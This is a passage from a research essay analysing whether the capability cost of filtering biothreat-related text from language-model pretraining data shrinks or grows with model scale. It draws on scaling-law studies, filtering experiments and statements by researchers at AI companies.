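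Fitting a separate law to each set of models and comparing the floors would not work, because estimates of the floor are too uncertain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) refitted the law of Hoffmann and colleagues to 240 data points and got a floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69, with a standard error of 0.03. That error is larger than the 0.023 shift in the example. Lourie, Cho and colleagues had the same problem with much smaller models. Their fits to several different samples of 128 runs agreed well near the data but diverged widely when extended to larger models. Measuring the gap directly in matched pairs avoids some of this uncertainty, because anything that affects both models equally cancels out.

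Training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters, can also distort the gap. Lourie, Cho and colleagues found that small models are very sensitive to these settings. They could not reliably fit a scaling law with 16 combinations of settings per model size, and needed 256 to fit one accurately. If a researcher tuned the settings on unfiltered data and reused them for the filtered models, part of the measured gap could come from the tuning.

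Average loss on general text can also hide damage to boundary knowledge, just as a total MMLU score can. If virology made up 1% of the text, a loss gap of 0.1 on virology would add only 0.001 to the average, which is less than the noise between most runs.

### Why test scores can move differently

Developers and users care more about what a model can do than about its loss, and the two don't always change together. A multiple-choice score depends only on which option gets the highest probability. If the probability of the right answer rises from 20% to 29% while a wrong answer stays at 30%, the loss improves considerably but the score does not change. A further rise to 31% barely affects the loss but makes the model's answer correct. Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, argue that loss gives only a partial view of performance because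 it ignores how the right answer ranks against the others.

Over many questions, the usual result is an S-shaped curve. Scores stay near guessing while the loss is high, climb quickly over some range, and level off when the model knows nearly all the answers. Suppose that the score on a four-option test is

score = 25 + 75 / (1 + e^((R − m) / 0.1)),

where R is the reducible loss and m is the value of R at which the model is halfway between guessing and a perfect score. Take an easy test with m = 1 and a hard one with m = 0.37, and apply both to the model whose filter acts like a 20% compute cut. These curves are also invented.

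| Measure of the cost | C = 1 | C = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss gap | 0.023 | 0.008 |
| Compute penalty | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Score gap on the easy test | 4.2 points | 0.01 points |
| Score gap on the hard test | 0.03 points | 1.6 points |

The underlying effect stays the same as the models grow, but the cost seems to vanish on the easy test, because both models get nearly everything right, and to appear suddenly on the hard test, because the smaller models were both guessing. With the raised floor, the gap on the hard test at C = 20,000 would be 4.2 points, still within the 6.5-point margin of the benign biology test in *Deep Ignorance*.

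Scores on real tests are often less regular than this. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined results from 46 tests and found only 18 (39%) where scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, got worse as the loss fell, or showed no clear trend. Some evidence suggests that the jumps, at least, are predictable. Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, compared about 100 public models and found that several apparently sudden gains followed a smooth S-shaped curve that they could predict from smaller models. But *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction of test scores as a challenge.

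Filtering makes the prediction harder because it changes the training data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on the finding that models with the same loss have similar abilities, but they warn that this holds only when the training data stay the same. Lourie, Hu and Cho give an example with two general collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. For a given loss, the collection that seemed to produce better scores on a reading test changed when the researchers measured loss on computer code instead of web text. A filtered and an unfiltered model could likewise have the same loss on general text but differ in their ability at virology.

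## The case that larger models absorb the loss

Filtering does little lasting harm if a model can learn from the remaining text most of what it would have learned from the removed documents. Filtering would then act like a modest cut in compute, and the gap in loss would shrink as models grew. Different researchers have contributed parts of this argument. A harmless fact usually appears in many documents, some of which will remain after filtering. A model can infer some missing facts from related ones. Larger models also need fewer examples to learn a fact, so they can learn more from the remaining documents.

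### Facts that survive in other documents

When a filter removes some of the documents that state a fact, the damage depends on how many there were to begin with. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) measured how well models learned invented facts that appeared different numbers of times in their training text. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose steeply over roughly the first 300 appearances and levelled off at around 1,000.

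On that curve, a fact that appears 5,000 times could lose 60% of its appearances with almost no drop in accuracy, because 2,000 would remain. A fact that appears 300 times would be left with 120, and accuracy would drop sharply. Redundancy therefore protects the biology that textbooks and encyclopaedias repeat, such as how vaccines work, much better than it protects a result from a handful of papers.

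The numbers are probably higher in real text. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* notes that studies of natural corpora find much slower learning, possibly because they count documents that mention a subject without stating the relevant fact.

### Inference from neighbouring facts

General biology, chemistry and medicine could help a model work out facts that the filter removed. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether models can recover a censored fact from hints scattered across their training data. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 extra training on about 5,000 statements of the distance between an unnamed city, labelled only with a number, and known cities at least 2,000 km away. No single statement identified the city, but together they did. When asked which city the number stood for, the model was right 56% of the time. It could also use what it had inferred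 to distinguish the city's typical food from foods of neighbouring countries, assigning the right answer an average probability of 57%.

GPT-4 did better than the smaller GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both, as expected if larger models absorb the loss. But the two models may differ in design as well as size, so the researchers drew no firm conclusion about scale. They also found the ability to combine facts from training unreliable, and thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to show it on the much more complex problems that matter for safety. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) similarly casts doubt on whether models can produce new knowledge this way.

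Geography is also unusually well suited to this kind of inference, because distances to a few known cities are enough to determine a location. Much specialist biology is harder to infer. A model can use general immunology to help explain why a vaccine trial failed, but not to work out which of two similar vaccines did better.

An experiment on multilingual training suggests a similar division between general abilities and specific details. *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) removed documents containing more than one language. Translation scores fell by 56% and question answering across languages by less than 10%, while understanding and reasoning hardly changed. Translation depends on exact correspondences between languages, which are hard to infer from text in one language at a time. If biology works the same way, a filtered model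 might reason about an experiment as well as an unfiltered model but not know particular findings.

### Fewer examples per fact

In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained two small versions of each of four model designs, with around 200 million and 400 million parameters, on the same five billion tokens of Wikipedia. They then estimated how often each fact in a test appeared in that text. On facts that appeared fewer than 1,024 times, the larger model scored 2.4 to 3.7 points higher in every design. On more common facts, neither size was consistently better.

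A model that learns more from each example does not necessarily lose less when a filter removes some of the examples. Christoph and colleagues fitted the probability of recalling a fact that appears x times as

1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α,

where α is higher for models that learn more per example. For two models that share the design of Meta's Llama, α was 0.103 at 208 million parameters and 0.120 at 360 million. Suppose a fact appears 100 times and a filter removes half of those appearances. According to the formula, the smaller model's chance of recalling the fact drops from 45.3% to 41.3%, and the larger model's from 49.4% to 45.1%. The larger model loses slightly more because it would have learned more from the removed half.

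If α kept rising with model size, the loss in this example would peak at about 5 points when α reached 0.235, then shrink to less than 1 point at α = 1. The loss is greatest for models that can learn the fact from the full data but struggle to learn it from the filtered data. It could therefore eventually shrink in larger models even if experiments on small ones showed it growing.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found a sharper transition when they mixed invented biographies into web text and trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. If the biographies made up too small a share of the text, a model learned almost none of them, however long it trained. A 70-million-parameter model was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still could not recall them. Models quickly learned most of the biographies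 once either the share or the model size passed a critical value.

They attribute this to a model's limited capacity. Training lowers the average loss most by using that capacity for patterns that appear often, so a rare fact is worth storing only once learning more of the common patterns would barely lower the loss. A larger model reaches that point sooner. A fact must therefore make up some minimum share of the training text before a model learns it, and that minimum falls as models grow.

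To measure this minimum, Gu and colleagues used 10,000 biographies that appeared at different rates. The minimum share was proportional to

(parameters)^(−1.152),

so a model with ten times the parameters could learn facts about 14 times rarer. (Their theory had predicted an exponent of −1.283.) They also tested three families of public models, Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2, on questions about real people, places and things, using Wikipedia page views to estimate how common each fact was. Larger models again needed less popularity to answer reliably, but the rate of improvement varied between families.

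Under this rule, a model with a trillion parameters, about 150 times the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*, would have a minimum share about 320 times lower. Even if a filter removed 99% of the text on some harmless subject, the larger model could learn from the remaining 1% everything that the smaller model could have learned from all of it. But applying the rule at that size means extrapolating 150-fold beyond the largest model that Gu and colleagues trained, and they warn that a small model's results on a narrow subject may be a poor guide to how larger models will do.

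But an unfiltered model with a trillion parameters would also learn facts too rare for the smaller model, and a filtered version would miss many of them. It would lose every fact whose share before filtering was between 1 and 100 times the new minimum. As models grow, this range moves towards rarer facts without getting narrower, so the capability loss will shrink only if those rarer facts are fewer or less useful.

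Removing some facts can help a model learn others. Gu and colleagues found that a model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies. When they kept a random 56% of the biographies and showed each one more often, the model reached about 40% accuracy. A developer who replaced filtered text with additional harmless biology text might see some of the same benefit, though probably less in a frontier model, where capacity is less scarce.

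### A removal repeated at two sizes

*Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023) tested these ideas together on two scaled-down versions of PaLM, a Google language model, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. For both models, the researchers removed training examples that contained translations, about 0.5% of the total, and replaced them with other examples that contained two languages. The table gives scores for translation into English on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches a human one.

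| Languages, by amount of text available | 1B, all data | 1B, translations removed | 8B, all data | 8B, translations removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 12.5 | 5.1 | 24.0 | 22.2 |
| Medium | 2.9 | 0.8 | 13.0 | 10.2 |
| Low | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

For languages with plenty of text, the loss fell from 7.4 points in the smaller model to 1.8 in the larger one, a clear example of absorption. For languages with a medium amount of text, the loss rose from 2.1 points to 2.8, but fell from 72% to 22% as a share of the original score. For the languages with the least text, the smaller model had almost no score to lose, and a loss appeared only in the larger model.

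Harmless high-school biology is probably like the languages with plenty of text, and specialist virology more like those with less. The comparison is loose because translation is a skill, while much of virology is a collection of facts. The translation results also cover only an eightfold range of model sizes, and the larger model was probably undertrained because it was trained on the same amount of text as the smaller one.

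### Why a crude filter might be good enough

Rathi and Radford argue that sufficiently large models could make even an inaccurate filter work well. If a developer sets the threshold low enough, the filter will remove nearly all of the forget text and most, but not all, of the retain text. A large enough model could still learn the retain domain from what is left, but too little forget text would remain for it to learn the forget domain.

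Suppose that 1,000 documents cover the forget domain and 50,000 cover the harmless biology around it. An aggressive filter that removes 99.5% of the first group and 80% of the second leaves 5 documents on the forget domain and 10,000 on harmless biology. This is a terrible filter by ordinary standards, because about 98% of what it removes is harmless, but what remains has 2,000 times as many documents on harmless biology as on the forget domain.

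To test the idea, Rathi and Radford filtered medical text at several thresholds and trained models with up to 521 million parameters. With enough scale, more aggressive filters came closer to producing the intended high loss on medical text and low loss elsewhere. But they also made the models worse at predicting all text, including the text they were meant to predict well. At the sizes tested, increasing model size had not made up for the lost text. The claim that it eventually would is a prediction about much larger models, and a developer who relied on it would be using training compute to compensate for a poor filter.

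### Supplying the missing text

Some of the loss may not matter if users can give the model the information it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biothreat-related papers. The questions had to be hard for a non-expert to answer unaided but trivial with the abstract. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models and the unfiltered one all did well.

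O'Brien and colleagues treat this mainly as a weakness, because a filtered model can still use harmful text in its prompt. But it also helps legitimate users. A vaccine researcher could attach the relevant papers, or use a model that searches for them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company hosting its own model could connect it to a database of sensitive material for trusted users only. Those users would get much of the missing knowledge back, and the company would not have to train a second model.

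The questions were trivial to answer with the abstract, however, so the test shows only that the filtered models could still understand text they were given. An expert also has to know which paper to look for, notice when a result is implausible and weigh studies that disagree. Someone who knows little virology may not realise that there is anything to look up. O'Brien and colleagues observe that a model adds little for a person who could find the harmful text with the same search tool. It also adds little for a virologist who already has the right paper and wants a second opinion on it.

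Other experiments suggest that information in a prompt is a poor substitute for training. In *Connecting the Dots*, GPT-3.5 did worse on all five tasks with up to 200 training examples in its prompt than after training on the full set, and with the prompted examples it essentially failed three of the tasks. But the researchers did not let it reason in writing before answering, and GPT-4 made better use of the examples, so a current model would probably do much better.

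In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, the larger model scored 3 points lower when trained without the removed text, even with five sample translations in its prompt. For specialist biology, it would be worth testing a matched pair of models on tasks such as reviewing an experimental design, with and without access to the literature. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were too weak for such tasks.

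### Whether the filtered knowledge would come back too

If a large model can rebuild harmless knowledge from related material, it might rebuild the filtered knowledge in the same way. A small loss of capability would then be a sign that the filter had stopped working. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but they suggest that the trend could be "U-shaped". A sufficiently capable model might learn the filtered subject from the few samples that slipped past the filter, or from a few examples that a search tool put in its prompt.

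There are precedents for models learning from the text that filters leave behind. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, acquired some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* includes a more worrying case, in which the researchers removed all the text that their software identified as non-English. For languages with plenty of text, the smaller model's translation score fell from 12.5 to 1.1, nearly eliminating the ability. The larger model's score fell only from 24.0 to 17.3, apparently because it learned from text that the software missed and from similarities between languages that use the Latin alphabet.

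O'Brien and colleagues give a reason to expect biothreat knowledge to behave differently. They suspect that such scientific knowledge is precise and "arises only from a small subset of training documents". A filter could then remove nearly all of its sources, while ordinary biology would still appear in thousands of other documents.

Document counts give a rough way to check whether a model could recover one without the other. The numbers in this example are invented, except for two. The filter catches 98% of the documents it should, as the word list in *Deep Ignorance* did on its test set, and the number of documents a model needs falls with model size at the rate that Gu and colleagues measured. Suppose that a model with 6.9 billion parameters needs 300 documents to learn a fact. One with 69 billion would need about 21, and one with a trillion about 1. (The counts are for a corpus of fixed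 size. If the corpus grew without changing its composition, all of them would grow in proportion.)

| Type of fact | Documents before filtering | Documents after filtering | Learned at 6.9 billion? | Learned at 69 billion? | Learned at 1 trillion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook biology | 50,000 | 25,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Specialist boundary knowledge | 400 | 80 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Forget domain | 500 | 10 | No | No | Yes |

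Without the filter, even the smallest model would learn all three facts. With it, the smallest model learns neither the specialist fact nor the forget-domain fact that the developer wanted to remove. The middle model learns the specialist fact but not the forget-domain fact. The largest model learns both. In this example, filtering works as intended only for models with between about 22 billion and 130 billion parameters. To keep the forget-domain fact out of the largest model, the filter would have to catch more than 99.8% of the documents that state it.

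The width of that range depends on how many more documents survive for the harmless fact than for the harmful one. Here the ratio is 80 to 10, which gives a sixfold range of model sizes. For textbook biology the ratio is 2,500 to 1, and the range is nearly 900-fold. A model can therefore absorb the loss of widely taught biology at a far smaller size than it would need to recover the forget domain. But some boundary knowledge is as rare as the forget domain and so similar to it that the filter removes both at the same rate. Any model large enough to recover one will then recover the other, so the developer would need a filter that distinguishes the two more accurately, not a larger model.

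Even if the filter caught every document it targeted, a model could infer some of the missing knowledge from the documents that remain, and counts of missed documents do not measure this. In *Connecting the Dots*, models succeeded with simple facts that had thousands of clues each. Widely discussed biology is more likely to meet that condition than a narrow technical subject, but nobody has counted the clues for either, and models that reason at length may need fewer.

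Rathi and Radford think that filtering would remain useful even if its effect weakened in larger models. A model that had not absorbed the filtered domain in training would have to work through it in written reasoning to answer a question. Software monitoring this reasoning would have much more information than the user's question alone provides. The developer can monitor the reasoning only while it runs the model on its own computers, so this protection would not extend to a model whose parameters anyone can download.

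## The case that larger models lose more

A filter can only take away what a model would otherwise have learned. Small models learn facts that appear throughout their training text, while larger models also learn facts that appear in only a handful of specialist documents. Removing those documents therefore takes more knowledge from a large model than from a small one, which would have learned almost nothing from them. If this is right, the 2025 experiments showed little damage partly because their models were too small to have learned much from the removed documents.

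### Rare facts need larger models

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) provides the classic evidence. The researchers counted the training documents relevant to each question in two large sets of general-knowledge questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", a document counted if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. The counts overstate how often the answer appeared, since only a third of the documents the researchers checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question.

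Kandpal and colleagues then ran something close to a filtering experiment. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a collection of web text, then trained a second model of the same size after deleting every document relevant to a sample of the questions, which removed about 30% of the collection. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The deletion made little difference on questions that had few, because neither model could answer them. Testing only those questions would have made the deletion look harmless.

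That experiment used a single model size, but the BLOOM family covers several. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so a larger model has more of these answers to lose. The rise was slow. Kandpal and colleagues calculated that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on these questions. That is more than five million times the size of the largest BLOOM model, so the figure is not much use as a forecast.

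More recent evidence covers models closer to the frontier. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million scholarly works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. Each reference received a score from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. (One of the researchers co-founded the service that checked the references, but the other four tested it against human raters and found that it never accepted a fabricated one.)

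Larger models could recall less-cited papers. Among the references that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 got right, the median paper had 2,419 citations. For the 405-billion-parameter version, the median was 806, which is still well known by the standards of most specialist fields. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 on the rarer topic would take about 50 trillion parameters, although their rounded coefficients give a figure nearer 33 trillion. Either way, a model of well over a trillion parameters still lacked much of the specialist literature, and further growth would add knowledge that a filter could remove.

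Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with examples of two artificial tasks, at rates from roughly 1,000 examples per training step down to one every ten steps. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks. In a small model, updates from ordinary text overwrite what the model learned from a rare example before the next one arrives. A larger model has enough capacity to retain some of what it learned and build on it.

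Spacing the examples further apart made learning worse, even when the total number stayed the same. A filter that removes three of every four documents on a subject also makes the average gap between the remaining ones four times as long. The longer gaps wouldn't hurt a small model that was already forgetting each example, but a larger model that was barely retaining them might start to forget.

The argument also applies to skills. Huang and colleagues tested their models on examples that had not appeared in training, so the larger models must have learned to do the tasks and not just memorised the answers. Gu and colleagues found that the ability to calculate the slope between two points appeared suddenly once a model was large enough or the examples were common enough. A large model could therefore lose an unusual laboratory method or a way of analysing data through filtering, as well as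 individual findings.

Training for longer probably has a similar effect to adding parameters. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed one model through six stages of training and found that it learned many common facts early. Frontier models have more parameters and more training text than the models in *Deep Ignorance*. But Huang and colleagues did not test models above 4 billion parameters or unusually long training, so applying the mechanism to frontier models is an extrapolation.

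### A fact in 20 documents

Suppose a harmless fact about a virus appears in 20 documents and a filter removes 15 of them. Whether a model still learns the fact depends on how many documents it needs to see.

| Documents needed | Learned from all 20? | Learned from the remaining 5? | Cost of filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | No | No | None |
| 10 | Yes | No | The fact |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | None |

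If larger models need fewer documents to learn a fact, the capability loss from filtering rises with scale and then falls. A small model would not learn the fact even from unfiltered data, so filtering makes no difference to it. A mid-sized model would learn the fact from unfiltered data but not from the documents that remain after filtering, while a large model would still learn it from those remaining documents.

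If we assume, as before, that a model with 6.9 billion parameters needs 300 documents and that this number falls with size at the rate Gu and colleagues measured, the three models would have roughly 33 billion, 130 billion and 380 billion parameters. The loss would appear at about 72 billion parameters and disappear at about 240 billion. A researcher who tested matched pairs at 7 billion and 400 billion parameters would find no loss at either size and might wrongly conclude that there was none in between.

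A filter may be able to do this by removing less than three quarters of the text. In one of Gu and colleagues' experiments, a model with 410 million parameters learned about 80% of a set of invented biographies when they made up 40% of its training text, but almost none when they made up 30%. The biographies were a far larger share of the text than virology is of any real corpus, but the result shows how steeply learning can drop when a model is close to the threshold.

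Across a whole subject the change is more gradual, because some facts are much easier to learn than others. Smith and colleagues fitted the average score for references on a topic as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19.

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic. If a topic has 1,000 works, we can roughly model filtering out three quarters of the text about it as cutting S from 1,000 to 250.

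| Parameters | Score without filtering | Score with filtering | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 billion | 7.1% | 5.5% | 1.6 points |
| 70 billion | 25.4% | 20.5% | 4.9 points |
| 405 billion | 51.2% | 44.3% | 6.9 points |
| 10 trillion (extrapolated) | 89.2% | 86.2% | 3.0 points |

The loss more than quadruples between 6.9 billion and 405 billion parameters, peaks at about 465 billion and then shrinks. The peak comes at a smaller model size for well-covered subjects than for obscure ones. By the same formula, it would be at about 51 billion parameters for climate change and 1.4 trillion for rural school dropout. So as models grow, the loss in widely taught biology could already be shrinking while the loss in specialist virology is still growing.

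These figures show only the rough shape of the curve. The formula explains about 60% of the variation between models and topics, and it comes from comparing existing models, not from removing text and retraining. The number of scholarly works is also an imperfect measure of how often a fact appears, because a topic with fewer papers has fewer facts to learn.

### More facts lost, but less often needed

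Each fact is vulnerable over a limited range of model sizes, but the total loss could keep rising if each increase in size made a larger group of facts vulnerable. Rare facts seem to outnumber common ones. Smith and colleagues ranked 65,026 concepts in a database of scholarly works by how often they appeared, and found that the frequency of the concept at rank k was roughly proportional to k^(−1.23). If that relationship holds, a tenfold drop in the minimum frequency at which a model can learn a concept would let it learn about 6.5 times as many concepts.

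Combining this with Gu and colleagues' threshold gives a rough idea of how the losses might grow. A model with ten times the parameters can learn facts about 14 times rarer, and there are about 8.6 times as many of them. If a filter removes the same share of documents for every fact in a subject, the number of facts the model loses also grows about 8.6-fold. The losses might grow even faster, because specialist facts depend more on scientific papers, which made up most of what the *Deep Ignorance* filters removed from the final phase of training.

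But those extra facts matter less for predicting ordinary text, because each one comes up rarely. On the same assumptions, the share of text that depends on the lost facts would fall by about 39% with each tenfold increase in parameters. The gap in average loss could therefore shrink while the number of missing facts grew. Larger models would then appear less affected by filtering when measured by loss, but more affected when tested on specialist questions.

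The number of lost facts may grow more slowly in the most specialised areas. Smith and colleagues found that frequency falls much more steeply among niche topics, with exponents of about 3 to 4 instead of 1.23. The number would then only roughly double with each tenfold increase in parameters. It would also stop growing once a model had learned nearly everything in its training text, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on rural school dropout suggests that models are not yet close to that point.

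### What researchers ask of a frontier model

The effect of missing specialist facts depends on how people use the model. A school-level biology question usually tests one fact, but planning an experiment or reviewing a paper for a researcher requires many, so small gaps in knowledge can add up to a large loss of capability.

Some tasks require many specialist facts, so a small loss on each fact can become a large loss on the task. If a task requires ten facts and a model has a 95% chance of knowing each, independently of the others, it will know all ten about 60% of the time. If filtering lowers the chance for each fact to 90%, that falls to 35%. The benign biology test in *Deep Ignorance* could easily have missed a loss of 5 points per fact, but the resulting loss on the task is 25 points. The loss on real tasks is often smaller, because a model that knows one fact in a narrow field is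 more likely to know the others, and it can sometimes look up or work around a missing one.

Missing knowledge is also hard for a user to spot. When Smith and colleagues' models could not recall a reference, they often invented one or gave a real paper with the wrong details. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama model, 72% of references were fully correct and 13% could not be verified at all by the checking service. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the figures were 30% and 42%. If filtering made a large model behave more like a small one on virology, a researcher would get more mistakes that look plausible and would have to spend time checking for them.

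Letting the model search the literature can make up for some missing knowledge, but it helps less when the user does not know what to look for. Kandpal and colleagues found that giving models the right Wikipedia passage greatly improved their answers, especially to questions about rare facts, but those were simple questions with a known source.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) argued that a model adds little for someone who could search for the same text directly. Its first author, Kyle O'Brien, has since changed his mind. In an online post from autumn 2026, he blames his earlier view on thinking too much about the chatbots of the time (O'Brien, 2026). He writes that he knows how to program but still gets "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. He was worried about attackers, but the same applies to legitimate users. If an expert programmer gains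 that much from a model that is good at programming, an expert virologist could lose a lot if the model were poor at virology.

This is probably the best reason to doubt that the 2025 results carry over to current models, but no one has tested it directly. Neither *Deep Ignorance* nor Anthropic's report measured performance on research tasks, so their results don't show whether the loss would be trivial or serious.

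### Claims from inside AI companies

Frontier developers could have better evidence than outsiders. Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, wrote on X in 2026 that the company had looked into filtering out data on chemical and biological weapons and decided against relying on it. Removing only very specific information had relatively little effect on what the models could do in these areas. Broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved them, but that success would probably have required removing a very wide range of biology and chemistry, making the models much less useful for science.

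He also expected filtering to become less useful as models did more of their own research with tools. Anthropic had also tried filtering such data but did not think it gave enough protection. It preferred classifiers that monitor how people use a model, which are easier to update.

Wei's account suggests another way the cost could grow with scale. The calculations above apply one fixed filter to models of different sizes, but a developer who wants to keep the same level of protection may have to widen the filter as models get better at learning from the remaining text. The developer would then have to keep removing more boundary knowledge, even if larger models made up for the loss from any given filter. However, Rathi and Radford found that filtering the forget domain became more effective with size in their much smaller models, so the need for ever wider filters is not established either.

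Wei gave no figures for the loss of useful knowledge, and his most important claim is a prediction about a broader filter, not a measurement of one. O'Brien made much the same complaint in an online discussion of the post. He asked how much dangerous capability and nearby legitimate knowledge the filters had each removed, compared with an unfiltered model. He also asked whether Anthropic had used a simple list of banned terms or a more careful pipeline, and whether it had added safe data to try to make up for any losses.

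Two of his other questions matter especially for scale. He asked whether the tests were textbook-like, as WMDP and MMLU are, or realistic tasks designed by experts. A large loss on expert tasks would support the case that larger models lose more, even if textbook scores had barely changed. He also asked whether Anthropic had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. Another participant estimated that training a 6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens costs about $20,000, which a large company could easily afford. But if Anthropic's experiments were that small, we would learn little more about the frontier from them than from *Deep Ignorance*.

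The discussion also included an unsourced claim from one participant that Anthropic had filtered some weapons-related data from the training of Claude Opus 4. The aim was supposedly to keep the model below the level of biological and chemical risk at which the company requires stricter safeguards, but the result was inconclusive. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't show how much useful biology the model lost, because it concerns only how well the filter worked.

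Others wondered why Wei sounded so much less positive than Chen and colleagues, who had reported Anthropic's own encouraging results in August 2025. One guessed that the company had moved on to cheaper methods. The two accounts may not conflict. Chen and colleagues counted a drop of 2.9 percentage points on a multiple-choice test as a success, but that drop might well look small to someone trying to stop a frontier model with tools from helping a determined user.

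O'Brien had himself found it hard to reconcile the positive results from *Deep Ignorance* and Anthropic with negative ones from OpenAI. Until a company publishes matched comparisons, Wei's post is useful mainly as a sign that someone with access to internal results expects a large capability loss, not as evidence of how large that loss is.

### A separate model for scientists

Even a large loss of specialist knowledge might be acceptable if few people needed it. O'Brien suggested that a company could train a model on filtered data and then make two versions of it. More than 99% of users would get the general version. The company would train the other version further on the removed text and offer it only to people who registered in advance, such as biologists. He guessed that the general version might still be useful up to about the first year of a doctorate.

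This would work best if most of the danger came from the general public and most of the benefit from a small, identifiable group of scientists. If the removed documents made up 1% of the training tokens, training on them once would take about 1% as much compute as the original pretraining. The company would also have to turn the second model into an assistant, test it and decide who could use it.

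However, the group may be hard to define. Doctors, public health officials, students and scientists in neighbouring fields all use some of the same boundary knowledge, and many will not know in advance that they need it. A wider filter would require more of them to register and make it harder to keep the second model away from people who should not have it. A developer that releases its models openly cannot use this arrangement, because anyone who obtained the specialist version could copy it. Every legitimate user of that developer's public model therefore loses whatever the filter removes.

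## Experiments that apply one filter to models of several sizes

The most direct way to measure how the capability loss from filtering changes with model size is to apply one filter to the training data of models of several sizes and compare each with an unfiltered model of the same size. Three recent studies do this, and a fourth compares two filters at a single size. All four filter proxies for biothreat data, such as medicine or viral proteins, rather than biothreat data itself.

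In all three series, the capability loss within the filtered subject grows as models get larger, and it affects harmless uses of the subject too. The loss stays small in areas far from the filtered subject. The effect on boundary knowledge is much less clear, because none of the studies reports figures for it at more than one model size.

### What the experiments removed

Rathi and Radford trained models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, on web pages chosen for their educational value. Models this small learn too little about biological weapons for filtering to have a measurable effect, so they filtered out medicine instead and treated biology as the boundary knowledge. They defined medicine to include human physiology, immunology and virology as well as diagnosis and treatment. Public health, psychology and non-medical biochemistry stayed in the training data.

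They compared two ways of filtering. The usual way removes whole documents, and their classifier flagged 18% of them. By their labels, only half of the tokens in those documents were about medicine. The other way blanks out just the medical tokens, so a page about farming could lose a sentence on food poisoning and keep the rest. Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens, so a document filter must either discard many mostly harmless pages or let a lot of medicine through.

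*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range, with seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. About 99% of the training data was web text, code and general scientific papers. The other 1% was specialist material in four equal parts: papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and programs in Lisp, a little-used programming language. The paper is mainly about a method that confines each specialism to a removable part of the model, but it also includes filtered models for comparison. In the series across sizes, the filtered models were trained on the virology papers but not on the other three collections, so the results show how filtering out other material affects a model's ability in virology.

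The filter was also narrow. It removed collections of papers and programs but left any web pages on the same subjects, so the models could still learn some cybersecurity from general educational text.

In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia. Their weak filter removed only articles a classifier had labelled as biology, while their strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. A comparison at one size cannot show a trend with scale, but it is relevant to boundary knowledge because the filters differ only in how much of the surrounding science they remove.

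The experiment that used the most training compute used proteins rather than text. Proteins are chains of amino acids that biologists write as strings of letters, and a protein language model learns by filling in hidden letters. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 315 billion tokens each. One of their two widest filters removed all viral proteins, and the other also removed close relatives of those proteins from other organisms. The database records which organism each protein comes from, so they did not need a classifier to predict which were viral.

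### The cost inside the filtered subject

In models with 1.8 billion parameters, Rathi and Radford measured a compute penalty on medical text of about 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for token removal. Both penalties were smaller in smaller models.

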